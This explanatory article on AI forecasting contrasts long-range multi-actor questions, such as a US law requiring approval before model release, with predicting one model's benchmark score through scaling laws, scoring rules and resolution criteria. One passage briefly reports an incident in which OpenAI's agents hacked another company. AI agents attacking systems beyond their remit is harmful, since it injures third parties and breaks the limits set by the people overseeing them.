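# Forecasting long-range AI developments that involve many actors, compared with predicting a single system

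## What separates the two kinds of forecast

AI forecasting assigns probabilities to future developments in artificial intelligence, such as what systems will be able to do, how many people will use them, what they will earn and how governments will respond. Developers forecast before they commit money to a training run, while economists, officials and hobbyists on public forecasting platforms do so for other reasons. Some forecasts cover one system over a few months, and others cover what many companies, governments and users will do over years. Forecasters can go wrong on the longer questions by relying on habits that work for the short ones.

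Two questions, both open in December 2026, show the contrast:

- What percentage will Anthropic's next top model score on FrontierSWE v2, a test of software engineering?
- By the end of 2030, will a US federal law require approval before a developer can release an advanced AI model?

The benchmark question calls for a single-system prediction, a forecast of how one AI model or agent will perform on a defined measure, usually within months. The law question is a multi-actor question because its answer depends on the separate decisions of many companies, governments or users. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes predictability as a research field, places such questions on one scale. One end is a single query to a single system, and the other is the state of the whole field several years ahead. Questions along the scale differ in how far the forecaster aggregates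 over systems and users, and in the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome.

### Decisions, feedback and past cases

Anthropic decides almost everything that affects its next model's score, including how much computing power to use, what to train on, and when to stop. The forecaster can also start from the scores of recent models. Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released on 9 November, scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62.3%, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), which reproduces the developer's own figures. The next model's release date is less certain than its score, because the company can delay it by changing its plans. At the start of December, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed an Ars Technica report that Anthropic was pausing training of the model over worries about safety and self-improvement.

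A licensing law needs many more people to agree. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on advanced AI before Congress, and one of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. Such a bill has to clear committees, pass both chambers and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that an earlier bipartisan draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor.

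November's elections left Democrats with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those are comfortable majorities, but they fall short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. President Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. But a new president takes office in January 2029, almost two years before the question closes.

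A law is less likely to pass when more actors must approve it. Suppose it needs approval from four actors, each with a 70% chance of giving it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four approve is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. In practice the decisions are not independent. A serious accident or a swing in public opinion would push all four the same way, which raises the chance that they agree. If several bills are under consideration, one can still pass after another fails. Forecasting whether a law will pass therefore requires judging how these decisions affect one another, a problem that hardly arises when forecasting a single system's benchmark score.

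The two forecasts also differ in how soon feedback arrives. Anthropic will probably publish the score on release day. The question about the law could resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" until the last day of 2030. Sempere, a forecaster, argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that long questions leave people few chances to predict, check and improve. He adds that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule to learn from short questions but possibly a bad one over ten years.

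Forecasters have many past cases to draw on when they predict a single model. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 major models in 2026 up to 18 November, including 12 in the last six weeks, according to *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. But Congress has never passed a law of the kind in question, so a forecaster has to borrow cases from other technologies or other bills and argue about which are comparable.

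### Whether the measure holds still

Benchmarks are a firmer basis for forecasts than statutes over a few months, but over years they can stop being useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. The language model GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. Later models all scored in the high 80s, so the test could barely be used to distinguish them. Even an accurate forecast in 2020 of the best MMLU score in 2026 might therefore have been useless.

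Results depend on settings as well as age. According to the newsletter post *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index, an independent ranking of models, at its maximum effort setting, but the leading models tie at 62 one setting lower. The forecaster can account for this by naming the test version and the setting in advance.

Legal wording is harder to pin down, because legislators will keep changing it. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes another bill, which would make developers submit new models to the National Security Agency for a 30-day review, extendable by 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Careful readers could disagree about whether that amounts to approval. Current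 practice adds to the ambiguity. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does, while under the president's June executive order the government has no authority for mandatory licensing.

### Frontier records, the case in between

Many popular AI forecasts fall between the two kinds. A frontier-record question, for example, is about the best score any developer will have reached by a given date. The score is measured on a benchmark, as in single-system prediction, but it is the highest among competing developers, and the forecaster does not need to know which of them will achieve it.

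The forecast for the best score among several developers can differ greatly from the forecast for any one of them. Suppose five developers each have a 30% chance of passing some score by a given date. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five succeed or fail together, because they buy the same chips and copy the same techniques, the probability stays at 30%. The true figure lies between these two. The median, which the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of, shifts in the same way. With five independent developers of equal prospects, the median for the best score is at about the 87th percentile of the forecast for any one of them, since 0.87⁵ is roughly one half.

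The lead changes hands often. Sarma and colleagues report that four laboratories released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and that each briefly claimed top benchmark positions before the next overtook it. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Carbon stayed ahead on another test, AutomationBench, by 53.9% to 51.4%, according to figures TecAdmin took from Anthropic's own table.

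A record also never falls, so one company's delay may not hold it back. Anthropic's pause delays the answer to the benchmark question but might not change the industry's best score in 2027. If all the leading companies joined a slowdown, though, the frontier record would start to depend on the same kind of bargaining and politics as a law.

### Existing, being in use, and changing society

People often think two AI forecasts conflict when the forecasts are about different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability existence* is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows incorporate that ability. *Societal transformation onset* is when AI begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

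A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045 can both be right. AGI here means, roughly, systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. If one laboratory has such a system in 2029, the researcher is right, even if nobody outside it has used the system. The laboratory may delay release for legal or strategic reasons. Customers then have to reorganise their work around the system, as factories took decades to do with electric power. The economist would also be right if, because of these delays, employment figures did not change much until 2046, as might happen.

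The researcher's forecast is close to a frontier-record question, since any developer's system could satisfy it. The economist's is entirely a multi-actor question. A licensing law like MONITOR would affect the interval between them by holding back the release of finished systems. The length of that interval requires a separate forecast, and Sarma and colleagues caution against basing it on historical intervals, because software spreads over existing networks and sufficiently capable systems might help with their own deployment.

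### Stating a forecast and scoring it

A forecaster answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, and predicts a number with a median and an interval. For example, a forecast of the next Anthropic model's score on FrontierSWE v2 might have a median of 76% and an 80% interval from 71% to 84%, which means an 80% chance that the score is in that range. Dates need more care because some events may never happen. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that Congress will never pass a licensing law cannot give a median date, but can give the probability that it will pass one by a particular year.

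Forecasters can produce such numbers in several ways. A base rate, such as the share of startups that succeed, is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past data and extends it. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from informed people and combining them. Scenario analysis works out several internally consistent futures to see how actors and events could interact.

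Forecasts made by any method can be tested for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who gives every bill in Congress the historical rate of passage may be well calibrated and still unable to tell a promising bill from a hopeless one.

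The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take three invented forecasts:

| Event | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
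| A new model beats its predecessor on a test | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| A committee holds a hearing on a bill this year | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| The bill becomes law this year | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.54, most of it from the one confident miss, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.18. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they actually believe. But the best possible expected score depends on the questions. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best expected score anyone can get is 0.21, which comes from knowing the bias and forecasting 70%. So if a forecaster's average score is worse on questions about laws than on questions about benchmarks, the difference may come more from the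 questions than from the forecaster's skill.

Rare events make the score even less informative. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. Until one happens, people who say 2% score slightly worse than people who say zero. Even after 50 years with one catastrophe, the scores are nearly the same, at 0.0196 for those who said 2% and 0.0200 for those who said zero.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

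A published forecast about AI's dangers may reach the people who vote on licensing and could affect what they decide, whereas an outsider's forecast of a model's score can't change that score once Anthropic has trained the model. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade", and that the company's chief executive published an essay urging slower development. Within days Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cited the warnings of experts and executives as a reason to legislate, and by early December he had introduced the MONITOR Act. The sequence suggests that the warnings may have influenced him, though he also wrote that he had heard such warnings for years, and WLRN says legislation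 was also spurred by an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Trump, by contrast, called the same predictions a "hoax".

In the 1950s the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, found a condition under which a forecast can come true even though publishing it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) restates their result with a response function R, which gives the actual outcome for each published forecast. If R is continuous, at least one forecast y* satisfies y* = R(y*), so it is correct once published. Suppose governments do more to prevent an AI accident when people believe it is more likely, so that the actual probability is 0.5 minus 0.4 times the published one. Publishing 50% then results in an actual risk of 30%, publishing 10% results in 46%, and publishing 36% results in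 about 36%.

Legislatures often break the continuity condition because they act all at once or not at all. If Congress acts only when the published risk reaches 50%, and acting cuts the risk from 60% to 10%, then no single published figure can be correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may randomise can still be calibrated in such cases. Over many of them, a forecaster who published 49% four times in five and 50% otherwise would see accidents in half, very close to the forecasts. But the published figures would hardly differ between cases where the risk was 60% and cases where it was 10%. Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts of this sort can explain none of the variation in outcomes.

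Scoring rules can also reward inaccurate forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that a forecaster who influences the outcome will usually score best by publishing a probability that differs from the actual one. In the accident example, publishing 39% gives the best expected Brier score but lowers the real risk to 34%. The forecaster's score suffers slightly from the inaccuracy but improves by more because the outcome has become easier to predict.

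A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues write that Moore's Law began as an observation about computer chips and became an industry plan because every firm expected to fall behind if it didn't keep pace. They expect optimistic AI forecasts to attract money and talent similarly, which would make even frontier records depend partly on forecasts.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts as the remedy. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if another event happens, so a forecaster can state the risk of disaster if governments do nothing and, separately, the risk if they respond. Sempere points out that if governments do respond, nobody can ever score the forecast that assumed they would not. The conditions are easier to observe for the licensing law. A forecaster can give one probability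 for a president who favours binding rules after January 2029 and another for a president who opposes them, and one of the two forecasts will have been tested by the end of 2030.

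## Predicting the performance of one AI system

A company planning an expensive training run can first train much smaller models by the same method, measure how performance improves with size, and extend the trend to the full budget. Before spending most of the money, developers use such forecasts to decide how large a model to build and what data to train it on.

Training a language model has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Developers measure pre-training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. They measure how well the pre-trained model predicts text by its loss, the average of −log p over some test text, where p is the probability the model gave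 to the token that came next. Lower loss means better prediction. Customers care more about what a model can do, so developers usually want to forecast benchmark scores too.

### From small runs to a large one

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Train a series of small models with increasing compute, keeping the data and settings the same.
2. Fit a power law that gives loss as a function of compute.
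3. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, that gives benchmark accuracy as a function of loss.
4. Put the large run's compute into the power law, and put the resulting loss into the sigmoid.

The power law usually has this form:

L(C) = a·Cᵇ + c

Here C is compute, b is negative, and c is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. Suppose a developer's small training runs fit L(C) = 1.6 + 1.2 × (C/10²⁰)^(−0.1). The loss is then 2.80 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 2.36 at 10²² and 2.08 at 10²⁴.

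The sigmoid can be written as:

Accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

In this formula, g is the score from guessing, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between g and 1, and k sets how steep the curve is. On a test with four choices per question, g is 0.25. If k is 6 and L₀ is 2.2, the three losses above correspond to accuracies of 27%, 46% and 76%. The smallest model barely beats guessing, even though its loss fits the power law.

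OpenAI described a forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted the power law to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and the fit closely predicted GPT-4's final loss on in-house code. OpenAI also used models with up to 1,000 times less compute to forecast results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For that forecast, it fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem, instead of to the loss.

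OpenAI limited its HumanEval forecast to problems that every small model could solve at least occasionally, because a small model may fail a hard problem thousands of times in a row, leaving no successes from which to estimate a trend. It sorted the remaining problems by difficulty, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Some other tasks didn't follow a consistent trend. In one called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this task as they grew larger, and extending that trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed it.

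### How far loss forecasts can be trusted

Loss is still the easiest result to forecast. Marin, an open research project, published a series of models called Delphi, trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOPs. It registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance, based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*.

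Predictions of a model's loss become less accurate the further they extrapolate in compute. *Meta Models* (2026) tested several forecasting methods on Delphi's larger runs, using data only from models of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The best method's predictions were off by 0.005 at 10²¹ FLOPs, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³. An ordinary power law fitted to the same data was off by an average of 0.149 across those runs, so accuracy also depends on the choice of method.

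The fit itself can also be ambiguous. Many developers use a version of the power law with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A computer searches for the five constants that best match the small runs, starting from a few thousand different guesses and keeping the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for other constants that matched the data just as well. On four published series of models, they extended equally good fits to 300 times the largest run and found that the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the search stopped short of the best fit. But on artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

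This can be reconciled with Marin's success because loss curves are very flat at large scale. In the invented example above, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOPs lowers the loss from 2.08 to 1.98, or about 5%. A 5% error in the predicted loss can therefore mean a tenfold error in the compute needed to reach it. This makes it much easier for a developer to predict the loss for a fixed budget than the budget needed for a target loss. In either case, it is safer to report the range that all the good fits cover than a single curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei provide an algorithm that computes this range.

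### From loss to benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are harder to forecast than loss because two models with the same loss can have different abilities. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on different mixtures of the same web pages, code and mathematics. With equal compute, the two series got different scores on tests of reasoning and common sense. They also found that published models with equal loss could score differently on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a misplaced comma counts as much as a wrong step in a proof, and the average can hide differences that affect the score on a particular test. A sigmoid fitted to the scores of models trained with one recipe may therefore be wrong for models trained with another.

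One response is to drop the loss and predict accuracy from compute directly. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, proposed this law:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose a model scores 25% and α is 0.2. Ten times the compute multiplies −log Q by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63, which raises the score to 42%. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They argue that the two-stage method does worse because errors in forecasting the loss add to the errors in the second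 stage. Their test was mild, though, because a factor of 6.7 is far smaller than the factors of 1,000 and more in the GPT-4 forecasts, and because they kept the recipe fixed, which avoids the problem that Ge and colleagues found.

Another response is to let a neural network learn the shape of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that forecasts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and the probabilities it gives to individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual sigmoid (logistic) law. The sigmoid did worse even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future losses, which a real forecaster would not have. The network also gives a range for each forecast, and its 80% intervals were close to calibrated, containing 77.6% of the results.

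The network uses data from the first 20% of the run it is forecasting, so the comparison doesn't show that a developer could have forecast those scores before training began. The network is therefore more useful for deciding whether to continue a run than whether to start one. The largest model in the tests had only 12 billion parameters.

### When small models score zero

Developers often most want to forecast scores on the hardest benchmarks, which small models fail completely. Scores near zero barely constrain where a fitted sigmoid curve starts to rise. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese open models. A sigmoid fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

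Their remedy is to make the test easier by giving the models hints. They might show a model the first 30% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with 70% of the words hidden. Small models then begin to score above zero, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints grow. Van Adrichem and colleagues fit a single curve to compute and hints together:

Accuracy = max(F, B + (A − B) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

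σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the basic sigmoid, C is the logarithm of compute, and H is the size of the hint. F is the score of models too weak to make any progress, and A and B are the upper and lower limits of the curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real test.

The method works because hints and compute have similar effects on the score. If β₁ is 1.5 for each tenfold increase in compute and β₂ is 3 for a full solution, then showing the model half the solution helps as much as using ten times the compute. The developer can therefore learn something about a large model without hints by studying a small model that is shown half the solution.

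Hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across three hard benchmarks and several families of models. For Delphi, the researchers used a stronger model to guide the weaker models' answers. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, they forecast the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%, while the ordinary sigmoid forecast was 13 points too low. However, the method needs reliable worked solutions, which developers may struggle to find for problems at the limit of what models can do.

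### What a compute budget can reach after post-training

Most of these laws describe models straight out of pre-training, but nearly everyone uses models that have also had post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (February 2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate how capable a model with a given amount of pre-training compute can become after post-training. They used scores from about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 more that they tested themselves, many of them different post-trained versions of the same base model.

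One method fits a curve to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, so about 2% of models should score higher. The fitting rule penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for being a point below a model's score as for being a point above it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models. The method doesn't use the top score because one odd model can distort it. For example, one version of a small Llama model scored 48% on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, while the next best version scored 8%. A gap like that may mean the model had seen the test questions in training.

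The formula for the boundary is:

q(z) = y₀ + h · σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score, and h is how far the curve rises above y₀. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated boundary is 0.83 on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 0.54 on MATH Level 5, and 0.42 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

The constants y₀ = 0, h = 0.9, a = −35.6 and β = 1.5 can illustrate how a developer would use such a curve. They are invented, but they give the published figure for MATH Level 5 at 10²⁴ FLOPs.

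| Compute (FLOPs) | z | a + βz | σ(a + βz) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 23 | −1.1 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10²⁴ | 24 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 10²⁵ | 25 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 10²⁶ | 26 | 3.4 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The first tenfold increase in compute adds 31 points and the last adds 9. The developer can also work backwards from a target. For a score of 0.70, σ must be 0.70/0.9, or about 0.78, so a + βz is 1.25. Then z is 24.57, and the model needs about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. With that much compute, a very good post-training effort could reach the target, since 98% of models at that level of compute score lower.

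Zhang and colleagues tested their curves by fitting them to models from one period of a few months and checking them against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. But they checked only levels of compute that the earlier models had covered. The test therefore gives good evidence that the curves hold steady for a few months, but little evidence of how well they extend to larger models.

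### Forecasting from a release date

Outsiders often can't apply these formulas because companies no longer publish how much compute they use. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) worked from release dates instead. They forecast the best score by any developer, which is a frontier-record question, but they used the same kind of curve.

They chained two formulas:

Elo = c · date + d

Score = σ(e · Elo + f)

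Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line to the leading models only and the sigmoid to all models, because they expected the link between rating and score to be the same for leading models and the rest. METR, a research organisation, also plots progress against release dates, but measures it by task time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

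Before being used for forecasts, the method was tested on 38 older models by fitting it to the earlier ones and predicting the scores of the later ones. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points using Elo ratings, compared with 12.5 when predicting scores directly from dates. Replacing Elo with a summary of each model's results on other benchmarks reduced the error to 8.2 points, but many leading models lacked those results. Some of the tests looked only two months ahead, so they could not show how accurate the method would be over a year.

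In February 2025 they forecast results for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. They expected 54% for models in a simple agent scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and feeds it the results) and 87% for models in the best available scaffolds. Kanchwala (2025), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5*, reported in late November that Opus 4.5 had reached 80.9%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 77.9% and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%.

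The forecast was about six points higher than that score. That is a good result for a forecast made 11 months ahead, when the best public score with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that the forecast might instead be too low, because they had not allowed for new models that reason at length before answering. One possible cause of the error is that their sigmoid rises towards 100%, which would make forecasts too high if some of the tasks are faulty or impossible, but a single result isn't enough to confirm this. Forecasters in a 2025 survey by the group AI Digest answered a question about the same benchmark, so the forecast can be compared with human judgement.

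### How the curves fail, and how to notice

Post-training is the most common reason a curve moves. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest models in their data, which run from 2022 to 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test, the score rose only from 0.15 to 0.52. The gains probably differ because post-training can teach a model to work through a problem but adds much less to the facts it learned in pre-training. Models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics.

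If the curve has moved, too many new models will score above the fitted one. When the curve marks the 98th percentile, about four of 200 new models should beat it. If 20 do, only 90% are below the curve, and the forecaster should fit it again. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, too many models beat the curve mainly in mathematics and, to a lesser extent, in following instructions.

Tasks also respond differently to scale. Hu and colleagues found that as models grow, scores improve steadily on some tasks, level off on others, and get worse on still others. Their neural predictor's average error was 0.5 points on HellaSwag, which asks models to choose the most sensible ending to a passage, and 5.3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Repeated errors in the same direction on one task are a sign of trouble, even if the average over all tasks looks fine. Forecasting groups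 of problems separately, as OpenAI does, helps reveal such errors. An overall score would have hidden GPT-4's shortfall on the easiest group.

Saturation makes forecasting harder well before scores reach their ceiling. The invented curve from the table levels off at 0.9. Another curve, with a ceiling of 0.6 and *a* set to −35.2, also gives scores of about 1.5% at 10²¹ FLOPs and 6% at 10²², so a forecaster could not distinguish the two using small runs. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, the first curve gives 78% and the second 55%. A forecaster can check for this problem by leaving out the largest model and refitting the curve. If the estimated ceiling changes a lot, the data have not yet determined it.

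How people run a model can matter as much as its training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues built, and 62.2% in the best public one. Longer reasoning has a similar effect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning on and 60 with it off, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. The same model can therefore have two scores at the same date or level of compute, and no single curve can fit both. Pimpale and colleagues fitted separate curves for simple and elaborate scaffolds. Their two forecasts for January 2026 were 33 points apart, more than five times the error in the higher one, so a forecaster who got the trend right but the scaffold wrong would have been much further off.

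A forecaster who knows how much extra computing a model will use can sometimes include it in the formula. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to cover repeated attempts at programming problems, where a model succeeds if any attempt is correct. The extended law's predictions differed from held-out results by an average of 2.8 points.

### What the developer controls

A developer can prevent many of these failures because it makes the choices that cause them. It can keep the data mixture and model design the same from the smallest run to the largest, or train another series of small models before changing them. When Hu and colleagues applied sigmoids to models with new designs and new training data, the errors were about four times as large as for repeat runs of familiar models.

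The developer can also produce better data. For Delphi, van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller models that differed only in their random starting points, and averaged the scores. The average error of their hinted forecasts was 3.3 points with the copies and 10.2 without them. The developer can choose the scaffold and the amount of reasoning for the test in advance, and stop the run if early results are far from the forecast.

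No one has this kind of control over an industry. A forecaster who wants to know how many companies will be using AI agents in 2030 can't run a version of the economy a thousandth of the size several times and average the results, or make rival developers keep the same methods while fitting a curve. Part of this problem also applies to the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Pimpale and colleagues, since their data come from many developers who changed their methods over time. But every model in those studies took the same test, and forecasters of revenue, adoption or laws have no equivalent.

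## Writing a long-range question that can be resolved

A benchmark comes with fixed tasks, a scoring program and usually a public table of results. A forecaster who asks about a law or an industry has to write their own rules for deciding the answer, called resolution criteria.

Even benchmark questions need some rules. AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025 asked 421 people for the year's best score on SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the survey counted only scores from a single attempt at each task, which excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 had reached with five attempts. For Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, the survey used the August 2024 task list in case the test's creators changed it. Still, the final score on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, covered only five of its seven tasks, according to Epoch AI's *How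 well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Problems like this can reduce a forecaster's accuracy by a few points, but they rarely make a benchmark question impossible to resolve.

### Four steps

For a multi-actor question, the writer has to do more:

1. Choose an indicator that outsiders can observe.
2. Name the source that will settle the question, and the date on which someone will check it.
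3. Write down what happens if the source changes or disappears.
4. Add nearer questions that will resolve first and bear on the main one.

An indicator that is easy to observe can still stop tracking what it stands for. LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked what percentage of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030. A paper counts if its abstract contains a keyword from a list made for a 2024 study. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports some panelists' objection that scientists may stop mentioning AI in abstracts once everyone uses it, just as they no longer mention computers. The measured percentage could then fall while actual use rose.

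*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the same question a sensible fallback. If nobody has published an update of the study by 31 January 2031, the institute will repeat the study or pay someone else to. But the keyword list isn't public, so a new team would have to rebuild it and might get different percentages for that reason alone.

Deadlines cause problems when an event and its official confirmation are years apart. LEAP also asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. The criteria require a credible report of a solution from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many panelists with low forecasts argued that this made the early dates almost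 impossible, however good AI became. But the criteria mention a report of a solution, not an award. Panelists may therefore have been forecasting different events, which the criteria would have prevented by stating whether a prize had to be awarded.

### The licensing question in full

The question about a US licensing law can now be written out with its rules:

> By 31 December 2030, will a US federal statute be in force that forbids releasing some AI models without prior government approval? The answer is yes if, on any day up to and including that date, an Act of Congress that is in force itself forbids developers to release at least one class of AI models to customers or the public until a federal agency has approved the release. The Act may let an agency decide which models it covers, but it must cover them because of their general abilities, training compute or dangers, and not only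 because of a particular use, such as medicine. Approval includes a review in which the agency can block a release, even if the developer may go ahead when the agency misses its deadline. Otherwise the answer is no. The source is the text of federal statutes on the US government's official websites, checked on 31 January 2031, or any complete published copy if those sites are unavailable. If the text is unclear, three specialists in US administrative law who have made no forecast on the question will decide by majority.

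The clause about particular uses is important because US law already requires the makers of many medical devices, including some that consist of AI software, to get clearance or approval before selling them. Without that clause, someone reading the question literally could have resolved it as yes on the day it opened.

Executive orders don't count, even binding ones. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers report on their largest models. A later president might try to require licences in a similar way. The question would still resolve no, because the requirement would come from the order, which the next president could cancel with a signature. Someone who wants to know whether developers will need permission for any reason can ask a broader question, which should have a higher probability.

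Voluntary testing doesn't count either. President Trump has signed an order that sets up voluntary evaluation of the most advanced models and early government access to them, as Transformer reported in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. If every leading company took part and waited for the results, this would look a lot like licensing, but a company could still legally refuse.

The answer would be no if Congress passed a licensing law in October 2030 but the ban didn't take effect until the following July, or if the law left the list of covered models to an agency that hadn't finished it by the deadline. But if a ban took effect in 2028 and Congress repealed it in 2030, the answer would be yes, because the ban has to be in effect on only one day up to the deadline.

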